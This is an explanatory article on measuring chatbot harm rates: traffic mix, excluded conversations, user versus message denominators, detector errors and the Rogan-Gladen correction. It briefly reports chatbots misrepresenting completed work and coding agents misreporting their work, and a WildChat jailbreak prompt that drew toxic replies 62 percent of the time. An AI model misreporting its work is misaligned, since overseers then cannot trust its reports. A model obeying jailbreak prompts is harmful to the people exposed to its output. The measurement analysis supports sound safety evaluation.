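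Claude's overall harm rate depends on how many programmers use the chat product, and some of them are leaving it. The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, found that the share of computing and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai had fallen by 18 percent since August 2025, as coding moved to tools that use the API (Anthropic, 2026). A fall of that size would take a 40 percent share to about 33 percent. A harm that occurs only outside coding would then become 12 percent more common on Claude.ai, even if Claude answered every question as before.

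The mix of requests also varies with the day of the week and the time of year. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use rises from around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, when people ask for more emotional support and medical advice. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from a single day could therefore be quite misleading about some harms, such as bad medical or financial advice. Sampling a full week accounts for the difference between weekdays and weekends, but not for seasonal changes.

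Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. School holidays were one cause. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on a break and by 5 points where classes were in session. Another was an influx of casual users, many of whom joined after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl.

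New users may affect a chatbot's harm rate more than changes in existing users' habits do. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 percent of all the chatbot's tasks, and text generation rose from 6 to 12 percent. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, because newcomers used the chatbot differently from people who had joined earlier. ChatGPT's early users were disproportionately male, but Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, report that the gap has since narrowed dramatically. A company could partly check for the effect of new users by calculating its harm rate separately for people who signed up at different times.

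A launch brings in new users all at once, and some of them come to test the model's limits. In Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, the samples for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 began on release day, while the sample for GPT-5.4 began seven days after release and ended two weeks later. The samples also covered different times of year. GPT-5.1's ran from mid-November to early December 2025, while GPT-5.2's included Christmas, New Year and all of January.

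New features are harder to adjust for. If a chatbot gains the ability to send emails, the old mix contains no conversations that use it, so standardising on that mix gives them a weight of zero and leaves out the harms that the feature introduced. Williams and colleagues give a similar warning about their forecasts, which assume that future conversations will resemble recent ones. They list new applications, third-party tools, world events, privacy changes and seasons as reasons this may not hold.

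### Week-to-week variation in ChatGPT

For each of their 20 categories of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues also compared how much the rate varied between weeks of a single model's deployment with how much it changed from that model to the next. They excluded GPT-5.4, whose sample covered too little of its deployment, and weeks with unusually small samples.

The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent models, so for a typical category, a rate could move as much while one model was in service as it did when OpenAI replaced that model. The largest changes came with new models, however, as changes between models exceeded the variation within deployments above the 75th percentile.

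The weekly variation can't all be credited to users, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) and made other adjustments while each model was in service. Williams and colleagues say these changes confound the comparison. Chance also contributes, especially in the rarest categories. The study's graders found extremist content in 2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.1 replies, so a handful of cases could double or halve a week's rate.

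Comparing one harm rate from before a release with one from after it gives only weak evidence about the new model. A moderate difference could be ordinary fluctuation, and readers can't judge that without seeing how much the rate varied from week to week before the release.

### Conversations left out of the sample

A company that samples live traffic never draws from all of it. The sampling frame is the set of conversations left after all exclusions. Williams and colleagues excluded several kinds of traffic from theirs, and each exclusion could raise or lower the measured rate. The reasons given in the table are possibilities, not findings.

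| Left out | Why the measured rate could be too low | Why it could be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | People with something to hide may opt out | So may careful professionals with routine work |
| Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history | People may use them for embarrassing or illegal requests | Many may be trivial one-off questions |
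| Conversations with file attachments | A long document gives the model more to misreport | Many attachments may be ordinary office or school work |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Long work tasks give the model more chances to claim it finished something it didn't | Colleagues at work seldom ask for sexual or violent content |
| The API | Developers may build companion apps with few filters | Much of the traffic may be automatic translation or data extraction |
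| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Coding agents can misreport their work | Code rarely contains hateful or sexual content |
| OpenAI employees | Staff may deliberately provoke failures | Staff may mostly use the chatbot for routine work |

The researchers also studied only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before answering. They left out attachments because of technical limits in their processing system, and they caution that the rates best represent the filtered traffic.

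The size of the bias depends on how much traffic is missing and how different it is. If x is the share left out, then

R(all) = (1 − x) × R(sampled) + x × R(left out)

Suppose a company publishes a harm rate of 0.20 percent after excluding 30 percent of its conversations. If the excluded conversations have a rate of 0.05 percent, the true overall rate is 0.155 percent. If they have a rate of 0.80 percent, the overall rate is 0.38 percent, nearly double the published one. A larger sample of the remaining conversations would not help, because it would still leave out the excluded 30 percent.

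Excluding one group of users can also make the rate for one harm too high and the rate for another too low. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, found that Copilot users' goals lean towards gathering information, financial work and administration. If ChatGPT Enterprise customers are similar, leaving them out probably makes OpenAI's rate for sexual content too high as an estimate for all its users. For GPT-5.4, that rate was 110 per 100,000 assistant turns (chatbot replies). Leaving them out could also make the rate for misrepresenting completed work, 259 per 100,000, too low.

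### Who ends up in public chat collections

Outside researchers often rely on conversations that users have agreed to share. The best known collection is *WildChat*, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT's models through a public website in exchange for permission to publish the chats. They gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.18 percent of the chatbot's replies in WildChat as toxic, compared with 4.12 percent in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection, and 0.28 percent in ShareGPT.

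WildChat's rate is more than 18 times ShareGPT's under the same detector. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but the users also differ. WildChat required no account, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that its users may have had lower incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or been more interested in explicit or prohibited content. The last possibility has some support. Sexual content accounted for 88.5 percent of the toxic user messages, and 211 users sent one well-known jailbreak prompt, a text designed to get around a chatbot's rules, a total of 3,903 times. The prompt drew a toxic reply 62 percent of the time.

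The requests were also unusual. In a sample of English conversations, 62 percent began with a request for help with writing, mostly creative writing or something close to it. On ChatGPT, by comparison, Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, information-seeking and all kinds of writing together made up nearly 80 percent of conversations.

Users' unusual interests don't fully explain the toxicity rates in WildChat. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's replies were toxic more often than the users' messages. After June, the rate for replies fell sharply, to below the rate for users' messages. Zhao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to OpenAI's June 27 model update. Comparing the two rates gives a rough check on that explanation, because if hostile users had simply left, both rates should have fallen together.

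WildChat may also sometimes understate harm. In later data, Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of near-identical prompts, for jobs such as translation, that look automated. Such prompts probably produce few toxic replies, which would lower the rate. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore mostly used conversations from before September 2024, but even those resembled the conversations of Copilot's heaviest users more than those of its occasional users.

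WildChat can still help outsiders make rough estimates. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new replies to WildChat conversations and compared the resulting misbehaviour rates with the rates in ChatGPT's live traffic. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. The difference is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and came from unusual users.

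### How much does a change in traffic matter?

Changes in the mix can matter less than one might fear, and the best evidence for this comes from the same study. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour by having it answer conversations from GPT-5.2's time. Technical mismatches between their test set-up and the live product caused more of the largest errors than the shift in traffic did. To isolate the effect of traffic, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from both periods in the same set-up. They concluded that, with a perfect set-up, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 in the actual forecast.

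A factor of 2.5 is still large compared with the changes that companies report between models. Nine of the 20 categories changed by less than a factor of 1.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In such a category, a 2.5-fold change caused by traffic could easily hide the new model's effect or make it appear reversed. The two sets of conversations also came from the same product, only a few months apart, after the same exclusions. Traffic may differ much more between two companies, or between a consumer app and an office tool.

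## How does the choice of denominator change the figure?

Two analysts who agree on every harmful event in the same traffic can still publish very different rates if one divides by messages and the other by people. OpenAI reported both rates for distressed ChatGPT users in October 2025, so its figures show how far apart the two can be.

### The same week, by users and by messages

OpenAI reported three kinds of distress, each as a share of users and as a share of messages. The last two columns below convert these shares to counts, based on 800 million weekly users and 18 billion weekly messages, the totals used in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges*.

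| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 1.8 million |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit ideation or intent) | 1.2 million | 9 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 5.4 million |

For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. One such message is enough to count a person in the user share, no matter how many ordinary messages they also send.

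The suicide row is different because its two shares count different events. The message figure includes messages that only hint at suicidal thoughts, but the user figure includes only people who were explicit about a plan or an intention. Gizmodo and many readers treat the two shares as measuring the same event, once by message and once by user.

Most news coverage converted the percentages into numbers of people. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* multiplied 0.15 percent by 800 million users to get 1.2 million. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". Both statements are correct. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology, told BBC News (2025) that 0.07 percent sounds small but can be "quite a few people" among hundreds of millions of users.

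The counts are easy to mishandle, though. Gizmodo added the three groups to get "nearly three million people", but OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one problem. The number of different people could be from 1.2 million, with maximum overlap between the groups, to 2.96 million, with none. Futurism wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts, twice what 0.15 percent gives. The 2.4 million figure came from Wired, and EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* says it also covers people who put the chatbot ahead of loved ones, school or work.

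A count can also grow when an old rate is applied to a newer user total. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the number of users expressing suicidal plans or intent at over 1.35 million a week, which is the old 0.15 percent multiplied by a newer total of 900 million users. The share may have changed in the meantime, as OpenAI had warned it might. When the figures first came out, Platformer hoped for updated ones within six months or a year.

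### From messages to people

Suppose a share q of all messages shows signs of some problem, and each user sends n messages a week. If the affected messages were scattered at random among users, the share of users with at least one would be

1 − (1 − q)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that a single message is unaffected, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of a user's messages are unaffected.

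United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports more than 700 million weekly users and 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or about 25 messages per user per week (Gizmodo's totals give 22.5). With q at 0.01 percent and n at 25, the formula predicts that 0.25 percent of users would show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 0.07 percent, so the messages must be concentrated among fewer users, who each send an average of about 3.6 such messages a week (25 × 0.01 / 0.07). For emotional attachment, the formula predicts 0.75 percent, but OpenAI reported 0.15 percent, or about five such messages a week per affected user.

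These averages are rough because OpenAI rounded its shares heavily. A reported 0.01 percent could be from 0.005 to 0.015 percent, and that rounding alone means the average could be from about two to five messages per person. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether "messages" includes ChatGPT's replies. If it does, n is about 50 and the clustering is twice as strong.

Some people use ChatGPT far more than others. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of all messages from adults. This uneven use hardly affects the prediction, because q is so small that the formula gives almost exactly n times q. A person who sends 50 messages has about twice the chance of a person who sends 25, so the average is nearly the same whether use is even or uneven.

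The same calculation for suicide predicts 1.24 percent of users, eight times the reported 0.15 percent. Some of this gap comes from clustering and some from the message figure including implicit signs, but the published numbers aren't enough to work out how much each contributes.

Without the user figure, readers could not tell how many people sent the messages. The 1.8 million weekly messages with signs of psychosis or mania could come from 1.8 million people sending one each or from 18,000 people sending a hundred each, which would be very different problems for a health service.

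### From a week to a year

OpenAI's user figures cover one week. Imagine that the same 800 million people used ChatGPT every week for a year and that 0.15 percent of them expressed suicidal plans or intent in each week. If they were always the same people, the yearly share would also be 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million people. If every user had the same independent chance each week, it would be

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 = 7.5 percent

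or 60 million people. (If nobody ever appeared in the count twice, it would be slightly higher, at 7.8 percent.) The truth is presumably somewhere between, since suicidal crises last for a while and then usually pass. If each affected person had a single episode lasting four weeks, about 2 percent of users would be affected over the year.

Real users also aren't all active every week. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month is counted in about a quarter of the weekly denominators but always in the yearly one. OpenAI could work out the yearly share by counting distinct accounts over twelve months, but outsiders can't get it from a weekly figure.

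The period matters most when a chatbot figure is compared with a health statistic. A Meta page about teenagers and social media cites a US government survey in which 10 percent of 12-to-17-year-olds had serious suicidal thoughts in 2024. That survey asks about the past year. The difference in period could explain much of the gap between its 10 percent and ChatGPT's weekly 0.15 percent, a gap that makes ChatGPT's users look far less troubled. The rest reflects the different ages of the two groups and the difference between having a thought and typing an explicit plan to a chatbot.

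### A 65 percent fall from an unknown level

All the shares so far describe what users are going through. OpenAI published only relative changes for the quality of ChatGPT's answers in live traffic. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that did not fully comply with its standards by 65 percent for severe mental health symptoms, 65 percent for self-harm and suicide, and about 80 percent for emotional reliance. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, 2025.

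A 65 percent fall leaves 35 percent of the starting rate, which OpenAI did not publish. The table shows the effect of this fall under three invented starting rates, assuming one reply to each of the 9 million weekly messages with signs of suicidal thinking.

| Starting rate (invented) | Non-compliant replies a week before | After | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 31,500 | 0.35% |
| 10% | 900,000 | 315,000 | 3.5% |
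| 50% | 4.5 million | 1.6 million | 17.5% |

A company could truthfully announce a 65 percent improvement in any of these cases. Readers can conclude only that the new rate is at most 35 percent, because the old rate can't have been more than 100 percent. Estimating how many people were affected would take another figure, since a person in distress may receive many replies and only some may fall short.

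OpenAI published starting levels for its tests on difficult conversations, but they are a poor guide to the starting levels in live traffic, because the tests and the traffic evidently contain different conversations. On the suicide test, compliance rose from 77 to 91 percent, so failures fell from 23 to 9 percent. That is a drop of 61 percent, close to the 65 percent for live traffic. But on the test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of 89 percent, compared with 65 percent for live traffic. On the test for emotional reliance, they fell from 50 to 3 percent, a drop of 94 percent, compared with 80 percent for live traffic.

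Clinicians who compared replies found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. Their 52 percent for suicide and the 65 percent from live traffic are therefore improvements over two different products.

Companies also like to publish relative falls. In *About Chatbot Psychosis* (October 2025), Raicu quoted a warning from Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. She pointed out that OpenAI announced the 65 to 80 percent reduction in the subtitle of its post. OpenAI's researchers have since published absolute rates, per 100,000 replies, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

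### Of all messages or of the relevant ones?

Most messages to a chatbot give it little opportunity to do any particular kind of harm. For example, a chatbot asked to shorten an email is unlikely to give dangerous advice about a baby's fever. The harm rate is much higher if an analyst excludes such messages from the denominator.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) included only questions asking for advice on diagnosis or treatment, because bad answers to those are the most dangerous, and left out questions that merely ask for information. In late 2024, they put 222 questions to four chatbots through the public websites. The questions were mostly ones that a search engine had suggested, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" A physician then judged whether each answer was "problematic", meaning worse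 than a board-certified physician would write, and whether it was "unsafe", meaning that following it could hurt the patient.

The share of answers that were problematic ranged from 21.6 percent for Claude to 43.2 percent for Llama, and the share that were unsafe ranged from 5.0 percent for Claude to 13.5 percent for GPT-4o. All four models are obsolete, so these rates don't describe today's chatbots.

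Suppose that 2 percent of everything people type to a chatbot is a request for medical advice. An unsafe rate of 5.0 percent among those requests is then 0.1 percent of all messages, and 13.5 percent is 0.27 percent. The company could publish "one in a thousand" and a critic "one in twenty" about exactly the same answers. The general rule is

rate over all messages = share of messages that are relevant × rate among relevant messages

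if no other message can produce the harm. A company that publishes the first rate without the relevant share leaves readers unable to work out the last one, which is what a patient would want to know.

The same set of answers can produce different rates, depending on what is counted. Across the four chatbots, 275 of 888 answers were problematic, or 31 percent. But 142 of the 222 questions, or 64 percent, got a problematic answer from at least one chatbot, and only nine questions, or 4 percent, got one from all four. Each question also counts once, whether millions of people ask it or a few dozen. "How do I get rid of my headache?" has the same weight as "Can you breastfeed with HIV?", which was one of the nine. The rate for actual patients could therefore be lower or higher than the rate for this list, depending on whether chatbots do better or worse on common questions.

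Draelos and colleagues switch denominators when they estimate the scale of the problem. Their introduction gives 43 million as the number of US patients who ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. Their discussion treats 43 million as the number of questions and takes 5 percent of it to get "over 2 million unsafe responses" a month. Each of these patients asks at least one question a month, so the total number of questions is at least 43 million and probably higher. But many of those questions only ask for information, and the 5 percent rate was not measured on questions of that kind. These two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nothing in the study shows which is larger.

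### Google's one in 7 million

Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing examples that recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. Liz Reid, then head of Google Search, responded on May 30 in a post titled *AI Overviews*, as PPC Land recounts. In the post, Google reported a breach of its content policy on fewer than one in 7 million of the "unique queries" that had produced an overview.

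The one in 7 million figure is a rate of content policy breaches, not errors. Google explains a breach as information that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. It admits in the same post that "odd, inaccurate or unhelpful" overviews had appeared but gives no rate for them, so the figure is of very little use to someone worried about errors such as glue on pizza.

The denominator is unusual too. If "unique queries" means distinct wordings, a question that a million people type counts once. If people make 7 million distinct queries an average of ten times each, they make 70 million searches. When one of those queries produces a violation, the rate is one in 70 million searches if a single person typed it, but one in 700 if it went viral and 100,000 people typed it to see the result. Queries do gain popularity this way. Google reports that practically nobody had asked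 how many rocks to eat until screenshots of the answer spread.

The Decoder reported the figure as less than 1 in 7 million searches, dropping the word "unique" and the restriction to queries with an overview. According to TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?*, overviews appeared on about 15 percent of queries at first, and the share fell from 11 to 7 percent during June 2024. If we ignore repeated queries, one violation per 7 million queries with an overview is one per 47 million or so of all queries when overviews appear on 15 percent of them, and one per 100 million when they appear on 7 percent. Google could therefore halve its rate over all searches by showing half as many overviews, without making any of them safer. That would reduce users' exposure to violations, but it would not be evidence that the remaining overviews were better.

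### Views and people on Instagram

Social media companies had this dispute before chatbot companies did. In its transparency report for the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up five or six of every 10,000 content views on Instagram, which suggests that most people rarely see any.

That summer, the company also asked a random sample of users whether they had seen anyone insult, threaten, exclude or otherwise mistreat somebody else on the app (Instagram, 2024). The survey later became public as a court exhibit. The share who had seen it in the previous seven days ranged from 10.6 percent of people aged 45 and over to 31.1 percent of those aged 22 to 26.

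Both results can be right. If 0.055 percent of views contain bullying and the violations are spread evenly, the formula from earlier gives a person who views 500 posts a week (an invented number) a 24 percent chance of seeing at least one such post. Meta's share also covers only content that breaks its rules, whereas survey respondents decided for themselves what counted as an insult. And views of posts leave out private messages, where 68.6 percent of those who had received unwanted sexual advances said it had happened. Arturo Béjar, a former contractor for the company, used the surveys in his Senate testimony. He told senators that 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received such advances within a week (Fortune, 2023).

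Surveys can overstate harm too. Instagram found that 51.6 percent of respondents had experienced at least one "issue" in the past week, but the list of 22 issues included seeing too many ads and having the app crash. The survey asked each person about only five issues, chosen at random, so asking about all 22 would have produced a higher figure.

Instagram also asked how often each problem had occurred. Seeing too many political posts ranked 12th among the problems by the share of people who had experienced it, but 7th when the researchers multiplied that share by the average number of times it had occurred. Counting events instead of people can therefore change which problem a company decides to fix first.

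### Choosing a denominator for a decision

To compare two chatbots, it is usually best to put the same relevant requests to both and divide by the number of those requests. A rate over all messages would favour a chatbot with more programmers among its users, because more of its messages would be about code rather than the subject being measured. Dividing by replies can also mislead. Suppose two chatbots each give one dangerous piece of medical advice per 100 conversations, but one answers at once and averages two replies per conversation, while the other asks about symptoms first and averages eight. Their rates per reply are 0.5 and 0.125 percent. Dividing by conversations gives both the same rate, and it fits the way people use a chatbot for advice.

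A person deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know how likely it is that something will go wrong for someone like them over the time they expect to use it. If 5 percent of answers are unsafe and failures are independent, a patient who asks ten questions has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Failures probably aren't independent, so some patients will face a much higher risk and others almost none. An average over all users is particularly unhelpful to the family of someone who is suicidal. They would want to know how often suicidal users get a bad answer, which requires dividing by the number of conversations with those users.

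A health authority needs to count different people over a year and divide by the population it serves, including those who never use a chatbot. OpenAI's figures for the share of users in distress are more useful for this than for judging ChatGPT's safety, because they give some idea of how many people in crisis are turning to a chatbot. The authority also has to track the number of users. ChatGPT's user count grew by 12.5 percent, from 800 million in October 2025 to the 900 million that Michigan Public used. If the rate of unsafe answers per user had fallen by 10 percent over the same period, the weekly number of unsafe answers would still have risen slightly.

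## How much of the rate comes from the definition and the detector?

Nobody reads all of a large chatbot's traffic. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At ten seconds a message, reading one day's worth would take about 870,000 people working eight-hour shifts. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI's human reviewers are a tiny group who can't keep up with the disturbing content. A published rate for live traffic is therefore nearly always based on what a detector flagged. OpenAI has AI judges review millions of conversations, and they have found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. But detectors make mistakes, and somebody has to decide what they should look for.

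### What a detector reports when harm is rare

A detector's sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless cases it correctly passes. If a share p of replies is harmful, the detector reports

apparent rate = p·Se + (1 − p)·(1 − Sp)

This is the equation for user flags again, with Se in place of s and 1 − Sp in place of e.

Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. Out of a million replies, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the 999,900 harmless replies, or about 1,000. The detector's reported rate is about 11 harmful replies in 10,000, which is 11 times the true rate, and only about 8 percent of the replies it flags are harmful.

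Many detectors give each reply a score, and the company chooses the cut-off above which a reply counts as harmful. The table shows this detector at three cut-offs on the same million replies, using invented error rates.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful replies caught | False alarms | Reported rate per 10,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 99.995% | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50% |
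| Medium | 90% | 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 11 | 8% |
| Low | 98% | 99% | 98 | 9,999 | 101 | 1% |

The high cut-off gives the true rate only by luck, because it misses 50 harmful replies and flags 50 harmless ones.

OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote to its October 2025 figures on users in distress. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, its term for sensitivity. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

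The post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of OpenAI's detector, or mention any correction for errors. If OpenAI made no correction, a detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 could have produced the entire 0.01 percent of messages reported as showing signs of psychosis or mania.

A low measured rate limits how many false alarms a detector can have raised, but not how much harm it missed. Williams and colleagues used graders that flagged extremist content in 2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.1 replies, so the graders can't have wrongly flagged more than about 2 in 100,000.

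### Correcting for the errors

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (apparent rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, now known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. In the example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / 0.899, or one in 10,000, which is the true rate.

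The correction works here because we know the specificity exactly. If the company believes it is 99.91 percent instead of the true 99.9, the corrected rate is 2.1 in 10,000, about double the true rate. If the company believes it is 99.89 percent, the result is slightly negative, and the company would have to report zero. Either mistake amounts to one false alarm per 10,000 replies. To know the specificity that precisely, people would have to label about 380,000 harmless replies by hand. A mistake about sensitivity matters far less, since assuming 80 percent instead of 90 only raises the corrected rate to 1.1 in 10,000.

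Social media companies face the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, using a language model to label a random sample every day. They calculate that if 0.1 percent of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, about half of its flags are false. They therefore write the model's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms. They normally report the uncorrected rate, and apply the Rogan-Gladen formula once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate. They also find that most false alarms involve borderline posts and few involve innocent ones,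 so a rate inflated by them may still reflect a bad experience for users.

A company can avoid much of the difficulty by having people check the alarms. If reviewers discard the 1,000 false ones, 90 remain, and dividing 90 by the detector's sensitivity of 90 percent gives the true total of 100. The company can do this without knowing the specificity, but it still needs the sensitivity, which reviewers can't learn from the alarms because the missed cases aren't among them.

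### How 44 percent of replies can be risky

The definition of harm can change a rate even more than detector errors do. The auditing model in the *Safety Nudges* field study flagged 44 percent of 6,674 ordinary chatbot replies, while Williams and colleagues' graders flagged 2 in 100,000 for extremist content.

The auditing model checked each exchange against 14 categories of risk and flagged the exchange if it matched at least one. The most common category was "potential hallucination", which covers very specific factual claims that may be invented, false or unsupported. Other common ones were overconfidence, claiming abilities the chatbot doesn't have, and talking as if it had human feelings. Some categories cover the user's conduct, such as typing in a password or trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 647 warnings that participants rated, 198 included potential hallucination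 and four included unsafe or toxic content.

The auditor classed 93 percent of the flagged replies as low severity. It reserved "high" for an immediate and material threat to somebody's safety, security or wellbeing, and gave that label to 208 replies, or 3.1 percent of all replies. The researchers also counted warning episodes, treating a warning that recurred within three replies as part of the same episode. That reduced the 2,908 flagged replies to 2,059 episodes, or 31 per 100 replies. The headline rate for the same conversations could therefore be 44, 31 or 3 percent, depending on whether it counts all flagged replies, episodes or only high-severity replies.

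These figures are consistent with a rate of a few per 100,000 for extremist content, because a chatbot can be overconfident about a recipe without producing extremist content. The researchers warn that a flagged reply isn't necessarily harmful. The auditor had no access to the chatbot's memory, web searches or uploaded files, so it sometimes wrongly flagged claims based on them as unsupported.

It is also unclear how many flags were correct, even by the study's own definitions. On 100 hand-labelled conversations, 48 of which had a problem, the auditor's verdict matched the label 75 percent of the time. An independent person agreed with the labels 71 percent of the time. The auditor's figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers tried ten sets of instructions for the auditor on these same conversations and kept the best.

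Accuracy alone is not enough to correct the 44 percent. A specificity of 90 percent and a sensitivity of 59 percent would produce 75 percent accuracy on those conversations, and the corrected share of risky replies would be 69 percent. A specificity of 60 percent and a sensitivity of 91 percent would produce the same accuracy, but the corrected share would be 7 percent. (This assumes that the auditor makes errors at the same rate on single replies as on whole conversations.)

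### What moderation systems miss

A narrow definition has the opposite effect. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 conversations in which a deployed chatbot had publicly embarrassed or otherwise harmed the company running it. They wrote a corrected version of each and ran both sets through ten moderation systems. For comparison, they gave three general-purpose language models a list of hazards and asked them to act as moderators. The table shows some of the results.

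| System | Incidents caught, out of 68 | Corrected versions wrongly flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

(The paper's own "false positive rates" divide the false alarms by all alarms, not by the 68 corrected conversations, so some of them differ from the percentages here.)

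More than a third of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed involved misinformation, which a moderation system can't detect without a source of facts to check against. Many of the systems also judged one message at a time, so they could miss problems that only emerge over several. The general-purpose models were given whole conversations and the study's own list of hazards, so part of their advantage came from checking for the right things. A company that measured its harm rate with OpenAI Moderation would count the kinds of content the tool covers but miss almost all of the failures that got these chatbots into the news.

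The percentages are not reliable estimates for other traffic. Le Jeune and colleagues relied on publicly reported incidents and say the collection is too small for a quantitative benchmark. Even a system with no false alarms in 68 conversations could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent, and at that rate false alarms would far outnumber real cases of any rare harm in live traffic.

A poor set of categories can also hide problems that an AI judge detects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand with simulated customers. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. But in a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125. It could only score the agent on intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed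 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". The check that produced the failure rate didn't use those scores. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't recover the true rate from a check like this, because a check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100 percent, which makes the formula zero divided by zero.

### When the experts disagree

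Measuring a detector's errors requires a correct answer for each case, which usually comes from human judgment. For OpenAI, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time.

How disagreement between clinicians affects a rate depends on why they disagreed. If the disagreements come from random mistakes, two equally careful clinicians who agree on 74 percent of replies each misjudge about 15 percent. Suppose an update reduces the share of bad replies from 23 to 9 percent. A clinician with that error rate would judge 31 percent bad before the update and 21 percent bad after it, so an actual reduction of 61 percent would look like a reduction of about a third.

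The clinicians may instead have different standards. Suppose a strict clinician rejects 40 percent of replies and a lenient one rejects 15 percent, all of which the strict one also rejects. They agree on 75 percent of replies, yet one would report a failure rate nearly three times the other's. Two people's rates can differ by as much as the share of cases they disagree on, so at 71 percent agreement the gap can be as large as 29 percentage points. Adding more clinicians averages out random errors, but it can't show which standard is right.

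OpenAI's reviewers judged difficult cases and would presumably agree more often about everyday replies. Still, any correction based on human labels estimates the rate those people would have found if they had read everything, so a different panel could give a different "true" rate.

### Correcting an AI grader, step by step

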